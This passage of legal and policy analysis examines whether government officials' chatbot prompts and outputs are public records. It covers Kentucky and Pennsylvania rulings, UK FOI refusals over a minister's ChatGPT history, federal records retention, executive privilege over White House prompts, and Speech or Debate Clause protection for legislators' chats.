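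His second argument was that chats lose their protection once the city adopts them as part of a final action. The office answered that anything the city adopts will appear in the final document, which the public can read. That is true of the text itself. But if the mayor's office copies a paragraph from ChatGPT into a letter, readers cannot tell from the letter that ChatGPT wrote it, and that may be what the requester wants to find out.

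The office limited its ruling in a footnote, saying that it had not ruled out that an output could record final agency action and that its decision reflected Louisville's review policy. A Kentucky city without such a policy would have a harder time withholding outputs. It could still withhold prompts, because the office's reasoning about notes does not depend on the policy. The office accepted Louisville's account of how staff use ChatGPT and did not discuss any individual chat.

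Pennsylvania reached a similar position in February 2026. The public radio station WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, citing exemptions for working papers solely for an employee's "personal use" and for internal deliberations before a decision. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited*. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, of which WITF is a member, said that every AI chat is still "presumptively public" unless the agency proves an exemption.

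The personal-use argument is stronger when an employee asks for an explanation of a zoning term, since that chat works as a private note. It is weaker when the employee asks for a first draft of a press release, which is agency work done in the agency's name. The second exemption suits the press release better, but it applies only if the draft involved some deliberation.

WITF obtained one log from a trial of ChatGPT in state government. An employee had asked for a summary of an article on housing and land-use reform, and then whether other states had succeeded with the proposals. Some of the answer resembled language in Shapiro's new Housing Action Plan. The administration said the plan did not need to disclose any use of AI because the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". The resemblance is weak evidence that the plan drew on ChatGPT, since housing advocates commonly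 make the same proposals. About 2,500 Pennsylvania state employees use ChatGPT or other AI tools, so one log shows very little about general practice.

*"Preliminary" by Policy?* (Brummett, 2026), a post for the Kentucky Law Journal, cites Washington's exemption, which is much like Kentucky's, in support of the Louisville ruling. But Washington's supreme court held in 1994 that the exemption ends once the agency carries out the policy, so it protects drafts only temporarily, while Kentucky's protects them permanently. An Everett official who consults ChatGPT about an ordinance may be able to withhold the chat while the council is debating, but not after the ordinance takes effect.

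Other states protect drafts even less. Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, begins with a statute that makes state and local government records "the property of the people". North Carolina's supreme court refused in 1992 to read an exemption for deliberations into that statute, so Louisville's argument would probably fail there. In California, CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), written for the state's special districts, reports that one city received a request for its "generative AI records" and advises other agencies to prepare for similar requests.

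### What the released logs contain

Most of the logs Sanford read were mundane. Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets and asked ChatGPT to make emails friendlier. A library employee planned children's activities, and another employee asked for a polite way to decline a birthday party invitation. The cities redacted material in some chats, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation. A state with a broad records law can therefore still protect sensitive material line by line.

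Other logs recorded the kind of unfinished thinking that the exemptions are meant to protect. An Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider. A Bellingham employee wrote about having trouble persuading the city to fund climate action, which someone might not type if they expected a reporter to read it.

Some of the logs matter to voters for reasons unrelated to deliberation. One employee gave ChatGPT the campaign website of a boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that candidate. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter, written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt, backing a bill on police drones. The letter did not mention ChatGPT's role, although the city's IT department had told staff in July 2024 to label AI material released for policy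 decisions. None of the documents Sanford reviewed carried such a label.

The logs also show employees supervising the model carefully. ChatGPT sorted public comments on Everett's long-term plan and grouped 29 of them as worried about rapid development. The employee using it replied that those comments seemed mostly to support more housing, and asked whether the analysis was correct. A city that releases such a log can show that its staff check the model's work, which a written policy cannot do.

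A larger collection suggests that these cities were not unusual. *GovChat*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, assembled 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026 through public-records requests to 15 state and local governments in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. About 20% of the threads involved policy analysis, 16% contracts and 10% public outreach, alongside ordinary office work such as drafting emails. Of the chatbots' legal citations, 19% contained errors. The paper also describes chatbots misstating the law and officials delegating value judgments to them.

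These figures cover only governments that released their logs. The collection has no threads from Kentucky, Pennsylvania or any federal agency, and governments may have withheld or redacted the most sensitive chats, so the true share of policy analysis could be higher. Agencies also have their most plausible claim to protect deliberations in policy analysis and contracting, so exempting every draft would hide much of the use the public has most reason to examine.

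### Requests that cost too much

In the UK, the wording of the request has mattered as much as the content of the chats. In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. DSIT refused because of the cost (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). The export from OpenAI mixed his private and official chats, and the department estimated that separating the two and converting one of the data files would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work.

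The refusal helped the magazine because the department accepted that Kyle held his official chats on its behalf, whoever owned the account, and that only his private chats fell outside the law. The department also suggested a request it could afford to answer, for a plain text copy of the prompts he had made as secretary of state and the responses. New Scientist resubmitted its request along those lines, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, and an expert told the magazine that the eventual disclosure was surprising and could set a precedent.

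DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background. The department did not claim British law's exemption for the formulation of government policy, although the question about small businesses was close to his policy work. Because the chats were harmless, they are poor evidence of how the department would handle a request for a prompt about an unannounced bill.

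The department became less forthcoming after others made similar requests. In March someone asked for the official prompts of four other ministers in the department. DSIT (2025) refused in April, saying that the request would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on it because exempt material was scattered through a large volume of data. It added that the data included information unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, an odd reason because the request did not mention Kyle. On the same day the department refused a request for the chat logs of all its staff, along with the dates, names and internal emails about ministers' use (DSIT, *Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025). When somebody asked only for chats that ministers had conducted through government email accounts, it replied that it held nothing (DSIT, *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails*, 2025).

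Searching chat logs is a real burden for a department with thousands of staff. AI-written requests add to it, and authorities have told the regulator that these are growing in number and complexity, according to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). But the burden depends partly on how the department set up its tools. If ministers use a government account for official work, nobody has to separate their private chats from the rest. A request is more likely to succeed if it names one official, a short period and a subject, and isn't limited to one kind of account.

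Some requests turn up no logs. The Scottish Government, for example, told a requester that it held no transcripts for the first half of 2025 because ministers had confirmed that they did not use hosted AI models. A requester can do little to check such an answer beyond asking the regulator to investigate.

### Logs deleted before anyone asks

The public can't obtain chat logs that an agency has deleted, so access depends partly on which records agencies must keep. The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and procedures, and lets them destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The National Archives explained how these rules apply to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on August 21, 2026. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does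 not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or output becomes one depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or adding it to its own systems.

The National Archives gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot questions while exploring topics for a white paper, changes the paper's subject, and never uses or shares the answers. Those chats are probably not records. But a log of an employee's AI use becomes a record if the agency captures it for a disciplinary investigation. Under the same factors, the ChatGPT answers that Justin Fox collected for the humanities grants look like federal records, because he relied on the answers to select grants and included those answers in a spreadsheet that agency leaders saw.

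Chats that influence a decision not to act are harder to classify. Suppose an official asks a model for objections to a draft rule, finds one persuasive and drops the rule. The memo lists results that the agency "does not act upon" among probable non-records. The better reading is that dropping a rule in reliance on an answer is acting on it, and the chat may be the only evidence of why the rule was dropped. But an official deciding in a hurry whether to save the chat could easily conclude that it falls among the non-records because the agency took no action.

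The memo also says that an agency has not necessarily "received" text that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively keeps, unless someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system. This could encourage officials to leave sensitive chats on the provider's server. But the Act also covers what an agency makes, and the memo defines "made" to include whatever employees create in the course of their duties. An official's prompt fits that definition wherever it is stored. To count as a record, the prompt must also be worth preserving as evidence of the agency's work, which should not depend on which company's server holds it.

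Even a chat that counts as a record may not last long. Agencies can destroy "transitory" records, those needed for less than 180 days, once they no longer need them. They can destroy "intermediary" records, those used to make a later record, once the later record exists. Most drafting chats seem to be intermediary, so an agency could lawfully delete the prompts behind a report the day it finishes the report, before anyone outside the agency knows they exist.

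Automatic deletion makes public records harder to preserve because the software deletes chats by age, while the duty to keep them depends on how officials used them. Under a 30-day limit like the one on OpenAI's compliance logs, a chat that an official relied on for a decision will be deleted along with chats about scavenger hunts and spreadsheet formulas, unless someone saves it first. If the contract requires the provider to store nothing, the agency alone would have to keep a copy.

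Asking each official to sort their own chats is unrealistic. Federal agencies had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The National Archives already lets agencies avoid this problem with email by keeping messages according to the account holder's seniority rather than the messages' content. Agencies could treat chats the same way, keeping those of senior decision-makers for years and those of most other staff for a few months. This would preserve some trivial chats, but it would also prevent officials from choosing which of their own chats are kept.

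Once a FOIA request arrives, the agency must stop deleting the records the request covers. Before then, a requester has little power. The Supreme Court held in Kissinger v. Reporters Committee (1980) that FOIA does not require an agency to recover documents that left its possession before the request, and that private requesters cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to make the agency recover them.

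State and local officials can avoid leaving a log by using a chatbot without logging in. Bellingham and Everett released no chats by elected officials, but Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used both ChatGPT and Claude for work. She had not been logged in, so her account had saved nothing. Lund regarded the chats as "transitory", and said that she now makes sure to log in. The Kentucky ruling on Louisville's logs relied on a 1978 opinion that also says officials may destroy their notes "at will", so a city that successfully argues that every prompt is a note also gains some freedom to delete its prompts.

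### Should a review policy exempt every log?

There is a reasonable case for the Kentucky approach. Officials who expect publication may be less candid or switch to a personal phone. A general rule also saves an agency from reading thousands of pages to find the few that matter. Governments should want a person to check what a model writes, so it would be perverse if a city with a review policy had to release more than a city without one.

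But a policy is evidence of what staff were supposed to do, not of what they did. Everett told its staff to label AI-generated material, but they did so inconsistently, and the humanities grants show how little review can happen when officials are in a hurry. Nearly any sensible agency will require human review, as Louisville and Pennsylvania do. If that requirement alone makes every output a draft, the footnote in the Louisville ruling will rarely help a requester, and each agency can set the scope of its own exemption by adding a sentence to its policy.

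Brummett thinks the ruling is sound and advises agencies to build on it. He suggests that their policies require human review, ban copying and pasting, and define AI interactions as help with drafting. He concedes in his notes that a tribunal would be unlikely to treat such a policy as decisive by itself, and that Kentucky law forbids agencies from subverting the purpose of the Open Records Act. A policy written mainly to keep logs from the public could violate that prohibition.

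Whether a model's output is a draft depends on how the official used it, which an agency can often determine by comparing the chat log with the published document. If the official sent the text unchanged, it was the final version and the agency should release it. If the official rewrote it, the output is a draft, and the agency can claim whatever protection its state gives drafts. The agency should decide separately whether to release the prompt, because a candid question can deserve protection even when the answer does not. An agency could make these comparisons for a request about one letter or ordinance, but could fairly ask someone who wants a year of everyone's chats to narrow the request.

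The argument that the final document is enough for the public is weakest where the government has promised to disclose its use of AI. Pennsylvania's policy requires a prominent notice even when AI wrote only part of a document. If the state can withhold the logs because staff use AI only for drafting, nobody outside government can check whether a document without a notice should have had one.

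## Would executive privilege cover White House prompts?

Executive privilege would probably cover a prompt in which White House staff prepare advice for the President, and the privilege could survive even though the prompt went to a private company. No court appears to have ruled on this, so this answer is inferred from cases about tapes, memos and bank records. The relevant form of executive privilege is the presidential communications privilege. It protects more than the deliberative process privilege and is harder to overcome, but far fewer officials can use it.

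In October 2026 TIME reported that President Trump had spent hours asking Grok questions while Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. According to the extract in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, though *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. Little is public about which AI tools White House staff routinely use. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the health department and the government's personnel office use Grok to varying degrees, but those agencies are outside the White House.

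### From the Watergate tapes to advisers' drafts

The Supreme Court first recognised the privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). A special prosecutor wanted President Nixon's recordings for the trial of former aides accused of covering up the Watergate burglary. The Court agreed that a President needs confidential advice and that conversations with advisers are presumptively privileged. But Nixon made only a general claim of confidentiality and did not argue that the tapes held military or diplomatic secrets. The Court held that the prosecutor's specific need for evidence outweighed this claim.

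Three years later, in Nixon v. Administrator of General Services, the Court upheld a law that put Nixon's papers and tapes in government custody. It held that a former President can claim the privilege, but gave Nixon's claim less weight because neither of the next two Presidents supported it. The Court also considered sorting by government archivists a small intrusion because they worked for the executive branch and were "sensitive to executive concerns". That reasoning would not help a White House whose papers had gone to a technology company.

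Neither case settled how far the privilege extends below the President. The D.C. Circuit addressed that question in *In re Sealed Case* (1997), after the White House withheld 84 documents subpoenaed by a grand jury investigating Mike Espy, a former agriculture secretary. The court held that the privilege covers what senior White House advisers write, or request and receive, while preparing advice for the President, even if the President never sees the material. The privilege also covers members of their staff who have "broad and significant responsibility" for the advice. It does not cover agency staff, and the court warned against extending it to every White House employee.

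Rogers (2004), writing for a divided D.C. Circuit in Judicial Watch v. Justice Department, applied that limit to papers about President Clinton's pardons. The court rejected the government's argument that, because only a President can grant a pardon, the privilege covered the Justice Department's internal papers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) summarised the ruling as preventing the department from using this privilege for records that the President or the President's office had not "solicited and received". If a Justice Department lawyer asks a model to compare two pardon applications, the presidential privilege therefore does not cover the chat unless the White House requested and received that work. The department would have to rely on the deliberative process privilege instead.

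### Overcoming the privilege, and waiving it

Under In re Sealed Case, a grand jury or criminal litigant must show that the documents probably contain important evidence and that they cannot get it elsewhere with reasonable effort. The Espy grand jury met that test for what Espy and his lawyer had told the White House, because prosecutors could hardly bring a false-statement charge without those words. The Supreme Court has been more protective of the White House in civil cases. In a 2004 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, it told lower courts that a civil litigant's need for information weighs less than a prosecutor's.

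A FOIA requester can't overcome this privilege by showing need either. In a 2019 case about memos on the capture or killing of Osama bin Laden, the D.C. Circuit confirmed that FOIA's exemption for internal memos includes the privilege, and the government kept the memos secret. FOIA does not cover the President's closest staff, so the exemption matters mostly when an agency has a copy of their records.

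The D.C. Circuit has left open whether a President must claim the privilege personally in response to a subpoena. Courts have also not settled how far a former President can claim it against the sitting President's wishes. In 2021 the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol asked the National Archives for records from Trump's first term, including call logs, drafts of speeches and handwritten notes. President Biden declined to support a privilege claim, and Trump sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Trump in Trump v. Thompson, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court refused to block the release.

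The Supreme Court's order did not settle whether a former President can claim the privilege when the current one objects. The appeals court had concluded that Trump's claim would have failed even if he were still President, so the justices treated its remarks about former Presidents as non-binding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that a former President must be able to claim the privilege successfully over the current one's objection, since advisers would otherwise speak less freely for fear that a later President would release what they said. A President who uses a chatbot today therefore has some protection against a hostile successor, but its extent is unknown.

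### A draft memo in a chat window

Suppose a senior White House adviser drafts a memo recommending one of three responses to a trade dispute and asks a junior aide to shorten it. The aide pastes the whole draft into a hosted model.

Suppose a White House aide pastes a senior adviser's draft memo into a hosted AI model with the instruction "cut this to one page". The memo was already privileged because the adviser wrote it to advise the President, and the facts in it are protected too. The aide's instruction has a weaker claim, since someone who only trims text has no significant responsibility for the advice. But obtaining the instruction without the memo would be of little use.

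The model's answer may be easier to protect at the White House than at an agency. White House staff asked for it and received it, which fits the D.C. Circuit's wording, although the judges had human authors in mind. The court's concern for advisers' candour doesn't apply to a model, but the court was also concerned that documents close to the President reveal the President's own deliberations. A one-page version of the adviser's memo would reveal them whether a person or a model shortened it.

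Whether the aide's mistake ends the privilege depends first on whether the aide had authority to waive it. A junior aide cannot waive the President's privilege, just as a programme manager cannot waive an agency's. Courts have also generally refused to treat unauthorised leaks as waiving the government's FOIA exemptions. This argument is much weaker if the White House gave its staff the tool for such work, because the White House then chose to make the disclosure.

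It would next have to argue that sharing prompts with the provider does not waive the privilege. In re Sealed Case held that the White House had waived the privilege for specific documents it had voluntarily shown to outsiders. Read literally, that holding covers a technology company. But one of those documents had gone to Espy's lawyer, who had reason to use it in Espy's defense. A contractor that must keep prompts secret and has no stake in the trade dispute is closer to the consultants whom courts treat as part of an agency under FOIA.

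In 2007, during a fight with Congress over the firing of federal prosecutors, the Justice Department went further. It argued that executive privilege can cover White House conversations with people outside government, because Presidents need to gather information from them. No court adopted the argument in that dispute. It would also help the White House claim privilege over prompts to a model, but it would let a President extend the privilege to conversations with almost anyone.

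Wide circulation can defeat a claim of executive privilege even if every reader works for the government. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed well beyond the President's close advisers. An assistant that showed the adviser's draft to staff across several agencies could weaken the claim more than sending the draft to the provider's servers would.

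Even if the White House lost on all of these points, the damage should be limited. The pasted draft would lose protection, but the earlier versions and the adviser's notes would keep it, as with deliberative documents. An opponent who obtained the log would still learn which option the adviser favoured, which may be what the opponent most wanted to know.

### Personal accounts and the Presidential Records Act

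If the aide had used a personal account, the waiver argument would be stronger, because consumer terms let providers do more with the text. The White House could reply that the aide had acted against instructions. In *Records Retention Policy After Office of Legal Counsel Finding*, White House Counsel Warrington (2026) did not mention AI but told staff in April to avoid doing government business on personal devices, because litigants or Congress might then need to examine those devices.

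The Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies whether or not the privilege survives. It makes records of the President's official work the property of the United States and requires the President to preserve them. Since 2014 it has barred White House staff from using unofficial electronic messaging accounts for official business unless they copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. That rule may not cover chatbots, because the statute defines electronic messages as messages used to communicate between individuals. The general duty to preserve records has no such limit, so it should cover a chat about a presidential decision on any account.

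Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, told Trump in an October 28 letter that official prompts and responses belong to the United States, whichever chatbot was used (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing by November 11 on record-keeping, vendor contracts and access to the data. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires.

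On April 1 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional. Historians and transparency groups sued. On May 20, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the Act is probably constitutional and ordered the White House to comply. The government appealed, but the order stayed in force during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on October 16. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the judges pressed the government hard on its claim that the President owns the papers. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

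Bates's order does not bind Trump or Vice President Vance personally, which could make the Grok exchange harder to obtain. Bates had identified three kinds of records at particular risk: those the President or Vice President creates, those on personal devices, and those the President throws away. Questions that Trump typed into someone else's phone would fall into the first two.

The Act also controls when the public could read a chat that reached the Archives. Most presidential records become open to FOIA requests within five years of the President's departure, but a President can close some categories for up to 12 years, including confidential advice between the President and advisers or among the advisers. It is doubtful that Grok counts as an "adviser". If it does not, a President's question to a chatbot might stay closed for only the shorter period, while the same question to the chief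 of staff could stay closed for the longer one. A former President could still object on privilege grounds when the records were due for release. The Archivist would then have to follow the sitting President's decision unless a court intervened, so the question left open in Trump v. Thompson would arise again.

### When the company holds the chats

A committee that could not get the chats from the White House might subpoena the provider. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) treated the October letter as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face under a Democratic House. Democrats have since won the House, and from January 2027 Raskin and Garcia would normally chair the committees on which they are now the senior Democrats.

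The closest precedent is Trump v. Mazars (2020). House committees subpoenaed Trump's accountants, Mazars, and two banks for financial records of Trump, his family and their businesses. The companies did not fight the subpoenas, so Trump sued to stop them. The House argued that it was merely asking private firms for business records. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this, reasoning that Congress could otherwise avoid constitutional limits whenever a President entrusted information to somebody else. It was, he wrote, "after all, the President's information". A subpoena to xAI for Trump's chats should be treated the same way.

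Roberts told courts to consider whether Congress could reasonably get what it needs elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how well Congress has shown a genuine legislative purpose, and how much the demand would burden the President. A subpoena for one evening's questions about Venezuela would do much better on these factors than one for everything Trump ever asked Grok. The committee would also need a clearer purpose than the letter's claim that Americans "have a right to know", since Congress may investigate to legislate but not simply to expose. Considering a bill on how the White House may use commercial AI would be a stronger purpose.

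The first of these considerations gives the White House a practical reason to keep its own copies of the chats. If it has them, it can argue in court that the committee should negotiate with the President rather than go to xAI. If it doesn't, xAI's log may be the only source, and the President loses his best argument under Mazars.

Roberts declined to apply the stricter tests from the Nixon cases to Trump's financial records because the records were private papers and nobody claimed executive privilege over them. Those tests could apply to White House prompts. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit held that a Senate committee could have Nixon's tapes only if they were "demonstrably critical" to its work, and the committee lost, partly because a House committee already had copies. A court would probably apply a similar standard to the adviser's trade memo, and the Mazars factors to any official chats that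 turned out not to be privileged.

Mazars is less clearly helpful to the junior aide. Roberts was concerned with a President's papers, and an aide's questions about travel bookings are hardly the President's information. The pasted memo might be, because the adviser wrote it for the President. Few of these disputes reach a final judgment. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts prefer to let the two branches settle, and Mazars itself settled in 2022, three years after the committee issued its subpoena and after the D.C. Circuit had narrowed it.

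## Are legislators' prompts protected?

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause probably protects the prompts that members of Congress and their aides write while drafting bills, preparing for hearings or deciding how to vote. This protection does not depend on secrecy, so it should matter little that a technology company has a copy. The clause does not cover prompts about press coverage, constituents' problems or campaigns, even if they are in the same chat as protected ones. State legislators have a weaker privilege, and courts disagree about whether they lose it by consulting outsiders. No court appears to have ruled on a legislator's prompts, so these conclusions rest on cases about phones, email and paper files.

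### Chatbots in Congress

In March 2026 the office that runs the Senate's computers approved three chatbots for use with official Senate data: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that the Senate had allowed earlier versions since 2023, but only for research or with non-sensitive data. The approval memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, assures staff that what they put into Copilot Chat stays in Microsoft's government cloud, but contains no similar assurance about Gemini or ChatGPT. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices still could not use more advanced AI tools as of September.

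The House has approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) lists the approved versions as including ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, which the companies sell to individuals. Unless the House has negotiated other terms, chats on those plans fall under the consumer policies that counted against Heppner. The House also bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

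In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded:". An aide had copied them from the chatbot along with its answer. Luna said that most staff use such tools and that there was nothing illegal about it.

House guidance allows staff to draft legislation with AI, but forbids them to use it to finalise legislation, make personnel decisions or generate deepfakes, or to enter constituents' information. In August the Post found that most of the staff it interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined someone for breaking them. A former senior House aide described his office's use as "a free-for-all". Wilson (2026) told House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment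 in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that staff at every training session she ran on Capitol Hill were unsure what the rules permitted. She also said that security reviews of new tools often take more than a year, which gives staff a reason to use their own accounts.

Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may not write finished speeches with AI or upload constituents' personal information to it, and her office runs unannounced checks.

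### What counts as a legislative act

The clause mentions only "any Speech or Debate in either House", but courts read it to cover other legislative acts too. In Gravel v. United States (1972), Senator Mike Gravel had read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record and then arranged for a private company to publish them. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected the reading but not the publication. It also held that the clause protects an aide's work if it would protect the same work done by a member. An aide who asks Copilot to write an amendment therefore has the same protection as a member who does so.

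Under Gravel, an act other than speech or debate is protected only if it is "an integral part of the deliberative and communicative processes" of Congress. Nobody can sue or prosecute a member for a protected act, prosecutors cannot use it as evidence, and courts cannot compel the member to testify about it, whatever the member's motives were.

Much of the AI use that the Post found would meet this test. An aide used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, for example, and a subcommittee used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions for them. Research is harder to classify. Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. The D.C. Circuit considered a similar issue in 2023, in a case about another congressman's phone.

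In August 2022 the FBI seized the personal phone of Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania while investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 election. Perry claimed privilege under the Speech or Debate Clause over 2,219 messages, about 1,500 of them with people outside the House. He argued that the clause always protects a member's "informal factfinding" before a vote. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, held that it does so only if the House has authorised an investigation, and ordered Perry to disclose all but 164 messages.

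The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *In re Sealed Case* (Rao, 2023). Judge Neomi Rao wrote that the clause protects only some informal factfinding, so a judge has to apply the *Gravel* test to each message. She noted that the Supreme Court in *Gravel* had let a grand jury ask how the senator got his documents, which meant that acquiring them was not a legislative act. But she held that the clause protected Perry's discussions with other members about certifying the election and about a pending voting bill. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then sorted the messages on that basis in *In the Matter of the Search of the Forensic Copy* and let investigators have about four-fifths of them.

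Judge Gregory Katsas joined Rao's opinion but added that, in his view, the clause protects a member who collects information from willing sources to decide how to vote. Flood's question would qualify under that reading. It also has a good claim to protection under Rao's reading because it concerned a bill Flood was working on. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama, would have a harder time connecting those conversations to any business before the Senate.

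### Why telling an outsider matters less

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications, but the Speech or Debate Clause protects legislative activity, much of which is public. Anyone can read a floor speech, but no court can make the member explain it. Similarly, anyone can see that Claude wrote part of Luna's summary, but if submitting it was part of the amendment process, a litigant probably could not force Luna or the aide to answer questions about the chat that produced it.

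Disclosure to a provider therefore doesn't settle whether a prompt is protected. Rao wrote expressly that messages to people outside Congress may qualify for protection. If a message to a lobbyist about an amendment can qualify, a request to a model for help with the same amendment has at least as good a claim, whether a judge regards the model as a tool or an outsider.

The protection is also much harder to waive. In United States v. Helstoski (1979), prosecutors accused a New Jersey congressman, Henry Helstoski, of taking bribes to introduce bills that would let particular immigrants stay in the country. He had voluntarily testified to grand juries about those bills and given them copies. The Supreme Court still held that prosecutors could not use his past legislative acts at trial. It said that waiver, if possible at all, would require an "explicit and unequivocal renunciation" of the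 protection. By that standard, accepting a chatbot's terms of service would not be a waiver either.

An aide who breaks the House's AI rules by drafting an amendment in an unapproved account may deserve a reprimand but should keep the protection of the Speech or Debate Clause. In Coffin v. Coffin, an 1808 Massachusetts decision that the Supreme Court treats as a leading authority on the clause, the court held that a legislator's protection did not depend on whether the legislator had followed the chamber's rules.

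The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect material unrelated to legislation, even if another privilege fails. If an aide pastes a lawyer's advice about a district office lease into a personal ChatGPT account, the office has to rely on attorney-client privilege, with all its problems.

### One chat, several kinds of work

Much of members' daily work falls outside the clause. In Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979), a scientist sued Senator William Proxmire for defamation after Proxmire gave the agencies that funded the scientist's research a mocking award for wasteful spending. The Supreme Court held that the clause did not protect the senator's press release or newsletters, because the Senate did not need them for its deliberations. Rao applied the same reasoning to Perry's discussions with his staff about press coverage and media strategy. Helping constituents and pressing a government agency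 to make a particular decision also fall outside the clause.

This leaves some of the most revealing logs unprotected. One Republican aide told the Post that he had exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he pitched, who accepted and which exchanges went badly. After the Perry ruling, a claim that the clause covers this database would probably fail. Any exported texts that concern votes or bills would still be protected, but a judge would first have to separate them from the rest.

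An aide working on a surveillance bill might use a single chat to draft questions for the FBI director at a hearing, an opinion article under the member's name, a reply to a constituent whose passport is late, and a fundraising email. Only the first request is clearly a legislative act. A judge could order the office to produce the rest, but separating the requests is not simple, because a model normally uses the earlier part of a chat when it answers. The draft article may repeat the hearing strategy, so the office would need to ask to redact parts of that answer as well as whole prompts. Starting a new chat for each task would avoid most of this work.

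The House has already partly separated political work from legislative work. Its version of Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party, a politician or a political group, so staff who want to attack an opponent must write the text themselves or use another tool. This keeps some unprotected material out of the Copilot logs, but staff may enter it into accounts that the House does not control.

### Reading a log or using it in evidence

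Even when a chat is a legislative act, federal appeals courts disagree about what the Speech or Debate Clause forbids. The D.C. Circuit holds that it bars the executive branch from reading legislative material without the member's consent. The Third and Ninth Circuits hold that it only bars prosecutors from using such material as evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) describes the Third and Ninth Circuits' position only for criminal cases.

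The D.C. Circuit's rule on searches comes from United States v. Rayburn House Office Building (2007). FBI agents investigating bribery had searched the office of Representative William Jefferson of Louisiana and taken paper files and copies of his computer drives. The court held that the search was unlawful to the extent that agents could read legislative material before Jefferson had a chance to object. It reasoned that members and their staff would be less frank if they expected the executive to read their papers. The court let the government keep the material that was not privileged.

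In the Perry case, the government asked the court to confine that ruling to physical offices. Rao refused because a member's phone is just as certain to contain legislative material. The same reasoning should apply to an office's ChatGPT workspace where aides draft amendments. Rao also held that a member who loses such a dispute can appeal immediately, before the government reads the material. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, a party that loses a dispute over attorney-client privilege normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

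The Third Circuit's ruling in In re Fattah (2015) is closer to the facts of a hosted model because it concerned records held by a third party, as chat logs are when OpenAI holds them. The FBI had obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over the contents of the personal Gmail account of Representative Chaka Fattah of Philadelphia, who objected that some of the emails were legislative. The court held that the Speech or Debate Clause barred the government from using those emails as evidence against him, but not from seeing them. It reasoned that the clause was never meant to shield members from criminal investigation, and that prosecutors could hardly investigate members who could block any search that might turn up a legislative document. Lawfare's *Summary of Oral Arguments in Rep. Scott Perry Phone Seizure Case* reports that Judge Howell described the Third and Ninth Circuits as having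 rejected the broader privilege for "records or third-party testimony".

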